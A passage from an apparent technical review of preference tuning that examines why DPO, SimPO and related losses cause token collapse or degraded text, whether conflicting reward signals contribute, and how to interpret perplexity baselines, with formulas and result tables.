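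The tokens that took over typically started 17 to 39 nats behind, whereas the squeezing effect would boost tokens that the base model already favours. Most of those that took over in the driving runs had unusually long output vectors, which produce a large inner product with any offset in their direction. Many were so rare that they never appeared in WikiText-103, a corpus of about 100 million tokens, but Llama-2-7B collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf" when trained on UltraFeedback.

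### Testing whether the offset causes collapse

Li and colleagues tested this by manipulating the offset. When they added only $\bar b$ to the base model's hidden states, the dominant token became the top choice at nearly every position. Adding only the residuals rarely had this effect. Adding the offset during generation made an untuned model produce the dominant token on every held-out prompt, while adding random vectors of the same length did not cause a collapse. When they removed the part of the offset that pointed towards the dominant token, the model still collapsed, but onto a different token.

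They also tried to prevent the collapse during training with a method called centring. They subtracted the current offset from the hidden states before calculating the scores of rejected responses, so a larger offset no longer lowered those scores. In the main Llama-2-7B setting, the model still developed a long offset, but the offset no longer favoured a particular token and no single token dominated.

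Finally, they generated text from the collapsed Llama-2-7B while subtracting the offset's effect on the logits. The table also gives the log-probabilities of chosen responses as perplexities.

| Subtracted from the logits | Degenerate samples | Log-probability of chosen responses (nats per token) | Perplexity, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | −13.37 | 640,000 |
| Only the boost to "textt" | 22% | −8.73 | 6,200 |
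| Half of the offset's effect | 0% | −4.70 | 110 |
| All of the offset's effect | 7% | −5.34 | 210 |

A perplexity of 640,000 is 20 times what a uniform guess over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give. Subtracting half of a single vector's effect removed nearly all the excess, which is strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse in this model. The repaired model wrote normal text but did not use the answer format in the training data, so the tuning had not taught it the task properly.

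The collapse also occurred in a run that trained all the model's parameters, so it was not a side effect of training small adapters. Before that run, the researchers used the learning rates of two earlier runs to predict a collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it came at step 250. General growth in the size of the logits is also an unlikely explanation, because a penalty that shrank their overall scale 2.5-fold still left about 65% of the displaced probability on one token, compared with 74% without the penalty.

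### Why standard DPO survived

Li and colleagues treat a ranking loss as no longer widening the margin once the scaled margin reaches 5, where the gradient is about 1% of its initial strength. They call the corresponding gap per token the loss's demand. For a loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens, the demand is $5/\beta$, or about 42 nats per token at their β = 0.12. SimPO's target margin γ raises its demand to $(5+\gamma)/\beta$, which is 2.4 nats per token at β = 2.5 and γ = 1.

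Because DPO sums log-probabilities, it requires $5/(\beta T)$ nats per token for a response of $T$ tokens. With β = 0.1 and an average length of 182 tokens, this is only 0.3 nats. The base model favored its top token over the candidate by a median of 17.5 nats, far more than DPO or SimPO required but well below 42 nats.

The table compares these losses on UltraFeedback pairs. The runs used Llama-2-7B with adapters unless marked otherwise. The last column shows how often a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the tuned model's sample higher than the base model's.

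| Loss | Passes over the data | Demand (nats per token) | Median dose | Displaced probability on one token | Degenerate samples | Judge prefers tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 3 | 42 | 1.92 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 3 | 42 | 1.91 | 86% | 99% | 26% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 9 | 42 | 4.53 | 89% | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 3 | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
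| SimPO | 9 | 2.4 | 0.53 | 9% | 28% | 6% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 9 | 2.4 | 1.29 | 27% | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 2.4 | 1.30 | 45% | 86% | 3% |
| DPO | 3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 4% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 9 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 4% | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made almost no difference, so the reference model probably isn't what protects DPO. Low demand is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. The researchers also ran DPO with β as low as 0.0003, which by the same formula is a demand of about 92 nats per token, yet no run that summed log-probabilities ended with a dose above 1. Per-token ranking with β = 10 had a demand of only 0.5 nats and still produced strings of unrelated words. Summing seems to offer some protection that the demand doesn't measure.

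### Diffuse degradation and a more realistic start

The offset doesn't explain diffuse degradation nearly as well. SimPO's offset in the shorter adapter run was longer than that of the collapsed per-token run (114 compared with 84), but it didn't strongly favour any token. When the researchers added this offset to the base model, the resulting samples averaged only about 0.6 nats per token under the base model, compared with 3.1 to 4.3 for samples from the models trained with SimPO. The samples that failed fell into ordinary loops. Something other than the average shift, perhaps the residuals, must have scattered the words, but the researchers didn't identify it.

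A fixed vector can produce both kinds of damage in other settings. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes adding emotion vectors to the hidden states of several small models. At high strength, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model repeated words such as "contentment", which kept perplexity low. Qwen2.5 produced incoherent text with stray Chinese tokens and a perplexity above 2,400. The form of damage may therefore depend on both the model and the vector.

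Most of the ECHO runs began from base models. To test the usual order, in which SFT comes first, Li and colleagues took the Llama-3-8B checkpoint that SimPO's creators had fine-tuned and trained it with the official SimPO settings. No single token came to dominate, and the dose stayed below 0.4 for every token. But between three and nine passes over the data, the offset grew from 33 to 77, and sample perplexity under the SFT model rose from about 4 to 47. After three passes, two reward models scored the tuned model's samples higher than the SFT model's on 63% and 65% of prompts. After nine, those shares fell to 34% and 33%.

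This is probably the study's most important result for developers, because the starting point and settings were realistic. The standard repetition check flagged none of the samples after nine passes. Starting from SFT also seems to offer little inherent protection against single-token collapse. SFT widened the base model's preference over the candidate tokens by at most 22%, so the researchers expect it to delay collapse but not prevent it.

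### Controlling the offset

Centring leaves most of the offset in the model, so the proposed remedy adds a penalty. One version penalises the offset's length, and another, the loudness penalty, limits how much the offset raises any token's logit. The researchers combined these with centring and, on the driving data, a likelihood term for the chosen response. They tested the remedy on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with enough training to make each model collapse without the remedy.

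None of the four treated models collapsed. No single token received more than 20% of the displaced probability, and the token that received the most was always an ordinary one, such as a full stop. Pairwise ranking accuracy on held-out lists stayed between 94% and 96%. On Llama-2-7B, a likelihood term alone left 71% of the displaced probability on one rare token, and DPO-Positive left 81%. With the likelihood term, only 2% of samples were degenerate, because the rare token became dominant mainly after the end of the answer.

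The remedy was less reliable with eighteen passes over the data. On OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, the displaced probability moved to punctuation and to tokens that end the text early. Also penalising the residuals solved this for OLMo-3, but OLMo-2 began cycling through the forms of one word.

The remedy also needs the likelihood term to produce good text. On UltraFeedback, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored Llama-2-7B with the full remedy above the base model on 65% of prompts. This is no better than DPO, and the likelihood term without control of the offset reached 64%. Centring with a loudness penalty but no likelihood term reached only 17%.

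A developer who can use DPO has little reason to adopt the remedy, though it could be useful for ranking longer lists. Models trained on the full driving lists ordered unseen rejected responses correctly 82% to 92% of the time, while models trained on pairs usually ordered them incorrectly. This advantage did not appear on UltraFeedback.

### Better ranking, worse text

In seventeen Llama-2-7B runs on UltraFeedback with different losses and remedies, the better a model ranked held-out responses, the less often the reward models preferred its samples to the base model's (rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79). The reward models favoured models that had moved the displaced probability to tokens already likely under the base model.

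Some of this pattern reflects the choice of loss, since models trained with SimPO ranked responses better than those trained with DPO but produced much worse text. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that better ranking harms quality when the loss stays the same. The runs from the SFT checkpoint suggest that it does, because between three and nine passes, pairwise accuracy rose from 67% to 75% while the judges' verdict went from favourable to unfavourable.

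The offset could provide an earlier warning than the ranking score. In seven of the nine collapsing models with regular snapshots, the token that took over was among the eight that the offset boosted most, up to 1,200 steps before the takeover. Measuring this requires only the starting model and a current checkpoint. But some tokens will fill the top eight even in a healthy model, so a usable alarm would also need a threshold for the size of the boost. The researchers looked for the signal only after training had finished, and nobody has shown how many false alarms it would raise.

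### How far the evidence extends

All the ECHO results come from one group's October 2026 preprint, and no independent replication seems to exist yet. The comparison of 17 models used only the driving data, which is unusual for preference data. The loss was also unusual, because with pairs it amounts to SimPO with no target margin and a β about 20 times smaller than normal. Repeating the main Llama-2-7B settings with two more random seeds gave the same dominant tokens, but most other results come from single runs.

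Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide the closest independent evidence in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, where they trained small transformers on artificial sequences. The reward depended only on a token's class, so all tokens in a class were equally good. Without a KL penalty, the models settled on one token per class regardless of the preceding text. Training only the output layer prevented this, which suggests that changes in the shared hidden states caused it. However, these models were trained with rewards instead of preference pairs, and their choices were still correct. In similar experiments, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did not collapse onto one token per class, even without the penalty.

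## Whether conflicting reward signals cause collapse

One explanation for distribution collapse is that the training signals conflict. On this account, two signals, such as ratings for helpfulness and for harmlessness, favour different responses to the same prompt. No ordinary response satisfies both, so optimisation moves probability to unusual text that does. The base model assigns this text very low probability, so perplexity surges.

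Reward signals often disagree, but this leads to collapse only under particular conditions. Many prompts have an ordinary response that scores well on both signals. When a prompt has none, training can leave the model close to its starting point or make it follow the stronger signal, and the model can do either without producing unusual text.

Models can also collapse without any conflict. In the ECHO study, each list of driving responses had a single ranking. The rankings were consistent enough for Llama-2-7B to pick the best response almost every time, but the model still collapsed onto "textt". Whether conflict makes collapse more likely depends on the kind of conflict.

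| Kind of conflict | Example | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite labels on one pair | Seven people prefer response A and three prefer B | A smaller margin |
| Objectives that rank responses differently | The more helpful response is less safe | A trade-off, or a move to a third response that does fairly well on both |
| Objectives trained in sequence | Training for harmlessness follows training for helpfulness | Partial loss of the earlier preference |
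| Cyclic preferences in repeated training | People prefer A to B, B to C and C to A | Probabilities that keep shifting between responses |

### Opposite labels on the same pair

Suppose several people compare responses A and B, and a share $q$ of them prefers A. Write $u$ for DPO's scaled margin, which is β times the gap between $g(A)$ and $g(B)$. The average loss on this pair is

$$L(u) = -q\log\sigma(u) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-u)$$

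Its derivative, $\sigma(u) - q$, is zero at the log-odds that gave DPO's best gap earlier:

$$u^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses this result to analyse mislabelled preference data. The table applies the result with β = 0.1. The last column shows how much the odds of A over B grow compared with the reference model.

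| Share preferring A | Best scaled margin | Gap (nats) | Odds of A over B multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 58 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 22 | 3.5 billion |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Disagreement therefore limits the margin, which should make collapse less likely wherever a very large margin drives it. In the ECHO study, the per-token ranking loss required a gap of about 42 nats per token, well above the base model's typical 17.5-nat preference for its top token over the token that might take over. If only 80% of the labels on every pair had agreed, the loss at that study's β of 0.12 would have been lowest at a gap of 1.39/0.12, or 11.6 nats per token, which is below that preference. This is only a prediction from the formula, but it goes against the claim that conflict causes collapse.

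The limit applies only to the margin, so both responses can still lose probability together. Even when the labels are evenly split and the pair contributes no net gradient, training on other pairs can lower both probabilities through the shared parameters.

The limit also disappears in the case Fisch and colleagues analysed, where each pair has one label and the model can fit every pair separately. This holds even if very similar pairs have opposite labels.

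The 60% row shows that a small majority can still dominate. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed this in *No Preference Left Behind* when they trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B with DPO on preferences that reflected a range of opinions. Margins for the most common opinions rose during training, while margins for the least common ones stayed negative and kept falling. The researchers point out that opposite labels partly cancel in the loss, so training favors the majority's preference.

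Their alternative trains the model first to predict each opinion as often as it occurs in the group, and then to write a response that fits the predicted opinion, so people with different opinions no longer compete over the same response. The method matched the target range of opinions better than DPO on dialogues based on international survey answers and on film reviews. DPO lost minority views here, but reward margins can't show whether the text also became less fluent.

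### When the best compromise is a rare response

The strongest case that conflicting rewards cause collapse comes from adding two rewards together. In this invented example, a prompt has three possible responses. A and B are common under the base model, and each scores 1 on one reward and 0 on the other. C is rare but scores 0.8 on both. The last two columns show values calculated from the formula for the KL-regularised optimum with β = 0.05.

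| Response | Base model | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Sum | Optimum for reward 1 alone | Optimum for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.95% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 99.996% | 0.3% |
| B | 49.95% | 0 | 1 | 1 | Almost 0% | 0.3% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.004% | 99.4% |

Optimizing for either reward alone favors a common response, but optimizing for their sum favors C. Perplexity then surges, as the claim predicts. If we treat the choice as a single token, the base model's perplexity is about 2 on its own choices and about 960 on choices from the policy optimal for the sum.

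It depends on C having a large enough advantage. C becomes more likely than A only if its total reward exceeds A's by more than

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)} = 0.05 \times 6.21 = 0.31$$

C therefore needs at least 0.66 on each reward. With 0.6 on each, its probability would be only 5%, and with 0.5 it would stay at 0.1%. Some of the effect also comes from adding the two rewards without changing β, which makes the combined reward larger relative to the penalty. If the developer averaged the rewards instead, C's probability would be 29%.

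A single reward that gave A and B one point each and C 1.6 points would have the same optimum, so this result does not require conflicting rewards. Conflict matters because it can prevent the common responses from earning a high total, so that a rare response can earn the highest one.

Conflicting rewards can also prevent collapse. Suppose C is nonsense, but its first reward is wrongly set at 1.4, while A and B still get 1 and 0. That reward alone would raise C's probability to 86%. If a second reward gives A and B 0.5 each and C nothing, the two rewards rank A and C in opposite orders. The totals are then 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.4 for C, and C's probability falls to about 0.03%.

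Whether the original surge is harmful depends on the content of C. If someone asks about a dangerous drug combination, A might be a full explanation, B a refusal, and C a description of the warning signs and when to call a doctor. The base model may rarely write C, but a model that learns to do so has improved. But C might also be a string of reassuring phrases that both reward models overrate. The perplexity is the same in both cases, so developers would have to read the responses or have people rate them to tell the cases apart.

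The surge would also be far smaller for responses of realistic length. If A and C each had 100 tokens, a total difference of 6.2 nats would be 0.062 nats per token and would raise perplexity by about 6%. A string of unrelated words that is 300 nats less likely than A, as in the earlier example, would need a total reward 15 points higher than A's to become as likely as A at β = 0.05. Adding two rewards that range from 0 to 1 can't produce such a difference, though reward models with unbounded scores could.

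### Objectives that rank responses differently

Preference datasets often include ratings of each response on several objectives, so researchers can count how often those objectives favour different responses. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in 54% of pairs from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. In HelpSteer, where people rated responses on five objectives, at least two objectives conflicted in 12% of pairs when the researchers compared three objectives and in 18% when they compared all five.

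The simplest way to train on two objectives is to add their DPO losses with weights $w$ and $1-w$. Li, Zhang and colleagues write that the two losses are exact opposites when the objectives disagree on a pair, but their gradients are exactly opposite only at the start of training. For such a pair, the combined loss is $L(u)$ above with $w$ in place of $q$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is lowest at a scaled margin of 1.39, so this conflict also limits how far training widens the gap.

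Li, Zhang and colleagues then varied the amount of conflict. They took equal-sized subsets of each dataset with 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% conflicting pairs, and trained Alpaca-7B on them with two methods. DPO soups trains a separate model for each objective and averages their parameters. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) trains one model on the first objective's pairs and uses a reward model for the second objective to adjust the required margin. The researchers also tested DPO soups on an SFT-trained Llama-2-7B model.

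Plotting each method's scores on both objectives as the weights changed gave a curve of the best available trade-offs, called the Pareto front. More conflict lowered the front for both methods and both datasets, and the front fell further for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. At 90% conflict, the front for DPO soups was close to the untuned model's performance.

This is good evidence that conflict can undo the benefits of preference tuning. It is also evidence that conflict doesn't normally cause collapse, since a model that produced gibberish would probably score well below its starting point. In DPO soups, the two models probably learned nearly opposite changes, so averaging their parameters largely cancelled those changes. The fronts show reward scores, not perplexity, so they can't rule out milder damage.

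However, models trained on low-conflict data covered a narrower range of trade-offs, possibly because discarding conflicting pairs made the data less varied.

The remedy from the same study tests whether an ordinary response can satisfy both objectives. For each conflicting pair, the tuned models generate new responses, then criticise and revise them. A new response is kept only if its estimated reward is higher than that of both originals on every objective. DPO training then favours it over both originals. On BeaverTails, this improved the helpfulness reward by an average of 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by 3.0 over the baselines.

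These gains suggest that when two reward signals disagree over a pair of responses, there is often a third response that is better on both. Because the tuned models write the new responses, those responses are unlikely to be unusual for these models. But the filter relies on the same models' implicit rewards, so it could accept some responses that score well only because of errors in those rewards.

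*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) tests whether the conflict rate predicts MODPO's results. It combines helpfulness with one other objective at a time, using human ratings from HelpSteer and GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback. The table shows how often each pair of objectives disagreed in the training data and whether a tuned model improved on the SFT model in both objectives.

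| Second objective | Dataset | Conflict rate | Both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 3% | At every weight |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 7% | At every weight |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 20% | At two of five weights |
| Greater length | HelpSteer | 23% | At one weight |
| Conciseness | HelpSteer | 77% | Never |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 16% | Never |
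| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 18% | Never |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 19% | Never |

On HelpSteer, the results were consistent with the conflict rates. At 77% conflict, some weights produced more concise answers and others more helpful ones, an ordinary trade-off. The UltraFeedback models did worse than expected from their conflict rates. Some wrote responses of about 970 words, and more than 95% of responses contained a repeated sequence of four words or tokens.

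So the most extreme repetition occurred where conflict was fairly low. Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the responses with a repetition penalty and a block on repeated sequences. On UltraFeedback, the average length fell by 59%, and scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict between objectives may therefore have come from long, repetitive text. The new settings also changed the wording and content, so the researchers could not isolate the cause.

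These results are weak evidence for or against collapse. Almost any response of 970 words repeats some short phrase, and the software always picked the most likely token, which encourages loops. Training on the two datasets also started from different models, and each result comes from a single run. Tsoi and Dönmez measured length and repetition but not perplexity.

A preference can also conflict with a criterion that scores each response separately. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) studied pairs in which the preferred response was longer or contained a wrong answer. They varied the weight of these pairs when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept the other pairs at full weight. In their GSM8K data, the preference favoured more detailed explanations, and 71% of the preferred responses were incorrect.

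| Average weight on conflicting pairs | Change in length, HelpSteer2 (characters) | Change in probability of a wrong answer, GSM8K (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −46 | −13.8 |
| 0.3 | −30 | +1.6 |
| 0.5 | −15 | +2.9 |
| 0.7 | −5 | +4.1 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | +20 | +5.9 |

More weight on the conflicting pairs made the model favour longer or wrong responses more strongly. Liu and Yan explain that conflicting pairs push the model towards worse scores on the criterion, while the other pairs push it towards better ones. They estimate which effect will be stronger before training by dividing the total improvement across the other pairs by the total deterioration across the conflicting ones. A ratio below 1 predicts that plain DPO will make the model worse on the criterion, and this prediction was correct for all six datasets.

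The changes in the table can't reveal a collapse, because they are calculated from only the two responses in each pair. If both lost nearly all their probability to a third response but kept the same odds relative to each other, the result would not change. Liu and Yan report two different length increases for plain DPO on HelpSteer2, 20 and 59 characters, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

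Liu and Yan's comparison of generated text provides better evidence. Their method, Conflict-aware DPO, gives severe conflicts less weight and adjusts the margin during training. On 7,220 HelpSteer2 prompts, a judge model rated responses from the two methods, Conflict-aware DPO and plain DPO, as equally good 75.5% of the time. It preferred Conflict-aware DPO in 14.1% of comparisons and plain DPO in 10.5%. If the conflicting pairs had caused severe collapse under plain DPO, reducing their influence should have made a much larger difference. But Liu and Yan did not measure perplexity, so slight damage could have gone unnoticed.

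### Training on one objective after another

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a model's learned preference when it is trained on another objective. They used DPO with adapters to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then a second, for four pairs of objectives, each in both orders.

The table shows how performance on the first objective changed during training on the second. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the probability of the chosen response, relative to the rejected one, is higher in the tuned model than in the original, so 50% means no overall improvement. The last column gives the angle between the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage, where 180° would mean that they pushed the parameters in exactly opposite directions.

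| Dataset | Order of objectives | Scaled margin on the first | Accuracy on the first | Gradient angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.93 to 0.71 | 67% to 61% | 90.2° |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.73 to 0.23 | 66% to 55% | 90.4° |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 to 3.78 | 86% to 80% | 90.0° |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 to 0.72 | 66% to 57% | 90.1° |
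| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.07 to 16.93 | 96% to 96% | 90.1° |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.62 to 1.23 | 67% to 57% | 88.4° |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 8.20 to 15.11 | 85% to 88% | 89.7° |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 5.33 to 13.11 | 82% to 84% | 90.1° |

The second stage weakened the earlier preference in some cases and strengthened it in others. The preference weakened most when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The helpfulness and harmlessness data shared less than 1% of their prompts and contained no pair with opposite labels. The preference probably weakened because the new prompts and responses were different, not because the labels contradicted each other.

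Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main cause of forgetting, because the gradients were nearly perpendicular. However, the angles were just as close to 90° on UltraFeedback, where the two objectives clearly helped each other, so the measure failed to distinguish conflict from cooperation. Gradients with more than 80 million components can easily be nearly perpendicular. The researchers also compared them at only five to eight points per run.

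The second stage also changed the adapters more with the compatible UltraFeedback objectives (16% of their previous size) than with the conflicting HH-RLHF ones (9%). This fits the idea that agreement between objectives allows larger margins, although UltraFeedback also had about three times as many training steps.

The experiment doesn't show whether any of these models collapsed. Bhandari and colleagues scored existing responses and generated no text. For part of the analysis, they calculated each response's average log-probability per token, which can be converted into perplexity, but they reported only the differences between chosen and rejected responses. If both averages fell by the same amount, perplexity could rise greatly without changing those differences.

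### Preferences that form a cycle

People may prefer response A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity. No ranking satisfies all three preferences. This is a particular problem in iterative training, where each round uses responses from the latest model and may also replace the reference model.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this with IPO, the pairwise loss that aims for a fixed gap. Let $P$ be a table of the probabilities that people prefer each response to each other response. The model after round $t$ is then

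$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(P\mu_t)(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the distribution that supplies responses for comparison, and $(P\mu_t)(y)$ is how often people would prefer $y$ to a response drawn from it. The parameter $\lambda$ is the share of comparison responses that come from the current model. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows the current model, from 0 (a fixed reference) to 1 (a reference that developers replace completely after every round).

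Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $0.5 + a$. If all three responses start with nearly equal probabilities, those probabilities will oscillate without settling whenever

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With 80% majorities ($a = 0.3$) and all comparisons drawn from the current model, the probabilities can oscillate under a fixed reference when β is below 0.17. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the threshold rises to 0.40, and with $\alpha = 1$ the probabilities oscillate at any β.

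Consistent preferences can also lead to collapse. Chen, He and colleagues consider rankings in which, if response A ranks above B and B above C, people prefer A to C at least as strongly as they prefer A to B or B to C. If developers replace the reference completely after every round, entropy eventually falls to zero and the top response takes all the probability. Keeping part of the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the model can still come very close to it if β is small or the reference closely follows the model. Their analysis of DPO reaches similar conclusions.

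The model can therefore settle on a single response when the reward signals agree, but not when they form a cycle. A model in a cycle could still heavily favour one response in some rounds, so a single checkpoint might look collapsed. Measuring several successive checkpoints would distinguish cycling from collapse.

Chen, He and colleagues simulated both cyclic and consistent preferences with HelpSteer ratings. For every comparison within a set of four responses, they chose a quality at random, such as correctness or verbosity, and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic sets and 4,924 consistent ones. Over 3,000 rounds, weakening the penalty or making the reference follow the model more closely increased the average oscillation in the cyclic sets and lowered the final entropy in the consistent ones.

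The simulations updated the probabilities of four fixed responses and involved no language model. They show that conflicting reward signals can make training unstable. They can't show that the conflict produces gibberish, because there was no text on which to measure perplexity and probability could not move to unusual responses outside the set.

### Conflict inside a reward model

In RLHF, two objectives can interfere in the reward model, before the language model is trained. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Where at least one of the specialised models was right, a model trained on both objectives was also right an average of 57% of the time on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

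These averages overstate the interference. When the specialised models disagree about which of two responses is better, one of them must be right, so even random guesses can add to the total that the mixed model is expected to match. On one adversarial test, the harmlessness models were right 74% of the time, the helpfulness models 23% and the mixed models 21%. The mixed models had apparently learned to judge these responses much like the helpfulness models.

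Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons that were most active on each objective's data. Nearly half of these were shared by both objectives, though the shared neurons made up less than 5% of all neurons. Replacing the shared neurons' activations in a mixed model shifted its judgements in opposite directions, depending on whether the new activations came from a helpfulness or a harmlessness model. This is fairly direct evidence that the objectives compete for the same parts of the network.

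Conflicting reward signals could make a language model more or less likely to collapse. Even when the mixed reward models ranked responses correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the specialised models. If the differences between scores are also smaller, the same β keeps the language model nearer to its reference. But a less accurate reward model may overrate unusual text, and optimisation could push the language model towards that text. Tanwar and Atanasova trained only reward models, so they had no tuned language model whose perplexity they could measure.

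### What conflict-aware methods show

If conflict were a major cause of collapse, methods that reduce it should prevent collapse. Most are designed instead to improve the trade-off between objectives. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, RACO, which changes how training combines the gradients of several DPO losses.

A two-parameter example shows how RACO works. Suppose the first objective improves fastest in the direction $(1, 0)$ and the second in the direction $(-0.5, 1)$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the ordinary combined update is $(0.7, 0.2)$. Its inner product with the second direction is −0.15, so a small step would make the second objective worse. RACO searches for a nearby update that helps the objective that would otherwise do worst. If the correction can be half as long as the original update, the result is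 about $(0.54, 0.53)$, which improves both objectives.

The correction can give too much influence to an objective that the developer considers unimportant. RACO therefore caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at the weight the developer chose for that objective. For example, if the uncapped coefficients were 0.3 and 0.7 and the second objective had a weight of 0.2, the cap would lower only the second coefficient, to 0.2, and that objective's share of the correction would fall from 70% to 40%.

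Chen, Li and colleagues report better trade-offs on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. These gains show that simply adding the losses can leave a model less helpful or less safe than it could be. A fluent model can also have a poor trade-off, so the gains don't show that conflict had damaged the model's distribution. RACO also can't resolve two equally weighted opposite labels on one pair. At a margin of zero, their gradients are exact opposites, and no update improves both losses.

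Another approach is to combine separately trained models when a user states their priorities. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Merge and Guide* that averaging models that were each trained on one objective gives poor results. They instead merge models trained with several objectives in mind, then use a second merged model to adjust next-token scores during generation. They report better control and trade-offs, which again concern how well the model balances objectives.

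Methods that correct mislabelled pairs could increase the risk of collapse. Suppose 99% of careful labellers would prefer A to B, but 20% of the recorded labels are accidentally reversed. The share favouring A then falls to 79.4%, and DPO's best gap at β = 0.1 is 13.5 nats. Qu and colleagues' method reweights the training pairs to recover the result that clean labels would have given. In this example, full recovery would raise the best gap to 46 nats. The corrected model would represent people's preferences more accurately, but the larger gap could also push it further from its reference.

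## Perplexity baselines: what is scored, by which model, against what

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. Four combinations of text and scoring model are useful for studying preference tuning. Their perplexities can move in opposite directions after the same change to a model, so a report that "perplexity rose" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the text and the scoring model.

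| Measurement | Text | Scoring model | A rise means | A fall means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus perplexity | Human-written text | Tuned model | The tuned model predicts this text less well | It predicts this text better, perhaps because the tuning data resemble it |
| Sample perplexity | The tuned model's samples | Base or reference model | The samples are less typical of the original model | The samples are more typical, or more repetitive |
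| Chosen-response perplexity | Chosen responses from the preference data | Tuned model | Likelihood displacement | The tuned model has learned to expect these responses |
| Self-perplexity | The tuned model's samples | Tuned model | The tuned model spreads its probability more widely | It is more certain about each next token |

A change in perplexity can be harmless. A model that has learned an assistant's polite phrasing may predict novels less well, which raises its corpus perplexity without making it a worse assistant. Sample perplexity rises if the tuned model uses a useful answer format that the base model rarely wrote. It also rises if the samples turn into unrelated words, as happened in the ECHO study. Strongly repetitive samples in that study had low sample perplexity.

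### Entropy and divergence

Perplexity combines two things: how unpredictable the text is, and how far the scoring model is from whatever produced the text. A short derivation separates them. At one position in a text, suppose human writers continue with token $v$ with probability $P(v)$, and the tuned model gives that token probability $\pi(v)$. The model's average negative log-probability, known as the cross-entropy, is

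$$-\sum_v P(v)\log\pi(v) = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v) + \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{\pi(v)} = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)$$

The middle step subtracts $\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$ and adds it back. The same equation holds for averages over a whole corpus, and corpus perplexity is the exponential of the result.

Nobody knows the true entropy of human text, so a corpus perplexity of 14 doesn't tell us how much of that figure reflects the model's errors. But the base model, $\pi_0$, faces the same entropy when it scores the same text. Subtracting one log-perplexity from the other removes it:

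$$\log\mathrm{PPL}_{\pi} - \log\mathrm{PPL}_{\pi_0} = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The main reason to measure a baseline is to find out how much farther from human text tuning has moved the model. The tuned model's perplexity minus the baseline measures this change, and it is negative if tuning has moved the model closer.

The divergence from human text, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)$, is also Sullivan and Koller's measure of language drift. The total drift depends on the unknown entropy of human text, but comparing corpus perplexities on a representative sample of that text gives an estimate of how much drift has changed during training. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) traces methods for preventing collapse to earlier reinforcement learning research, citing *Sequence Tutor* (2017), which used KL control to keep a tuned model close to its original.

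For sample perplexity, the tuned model produces the text and the base model scores it. The same steps give the base model's average surprise, or negative log-probability:

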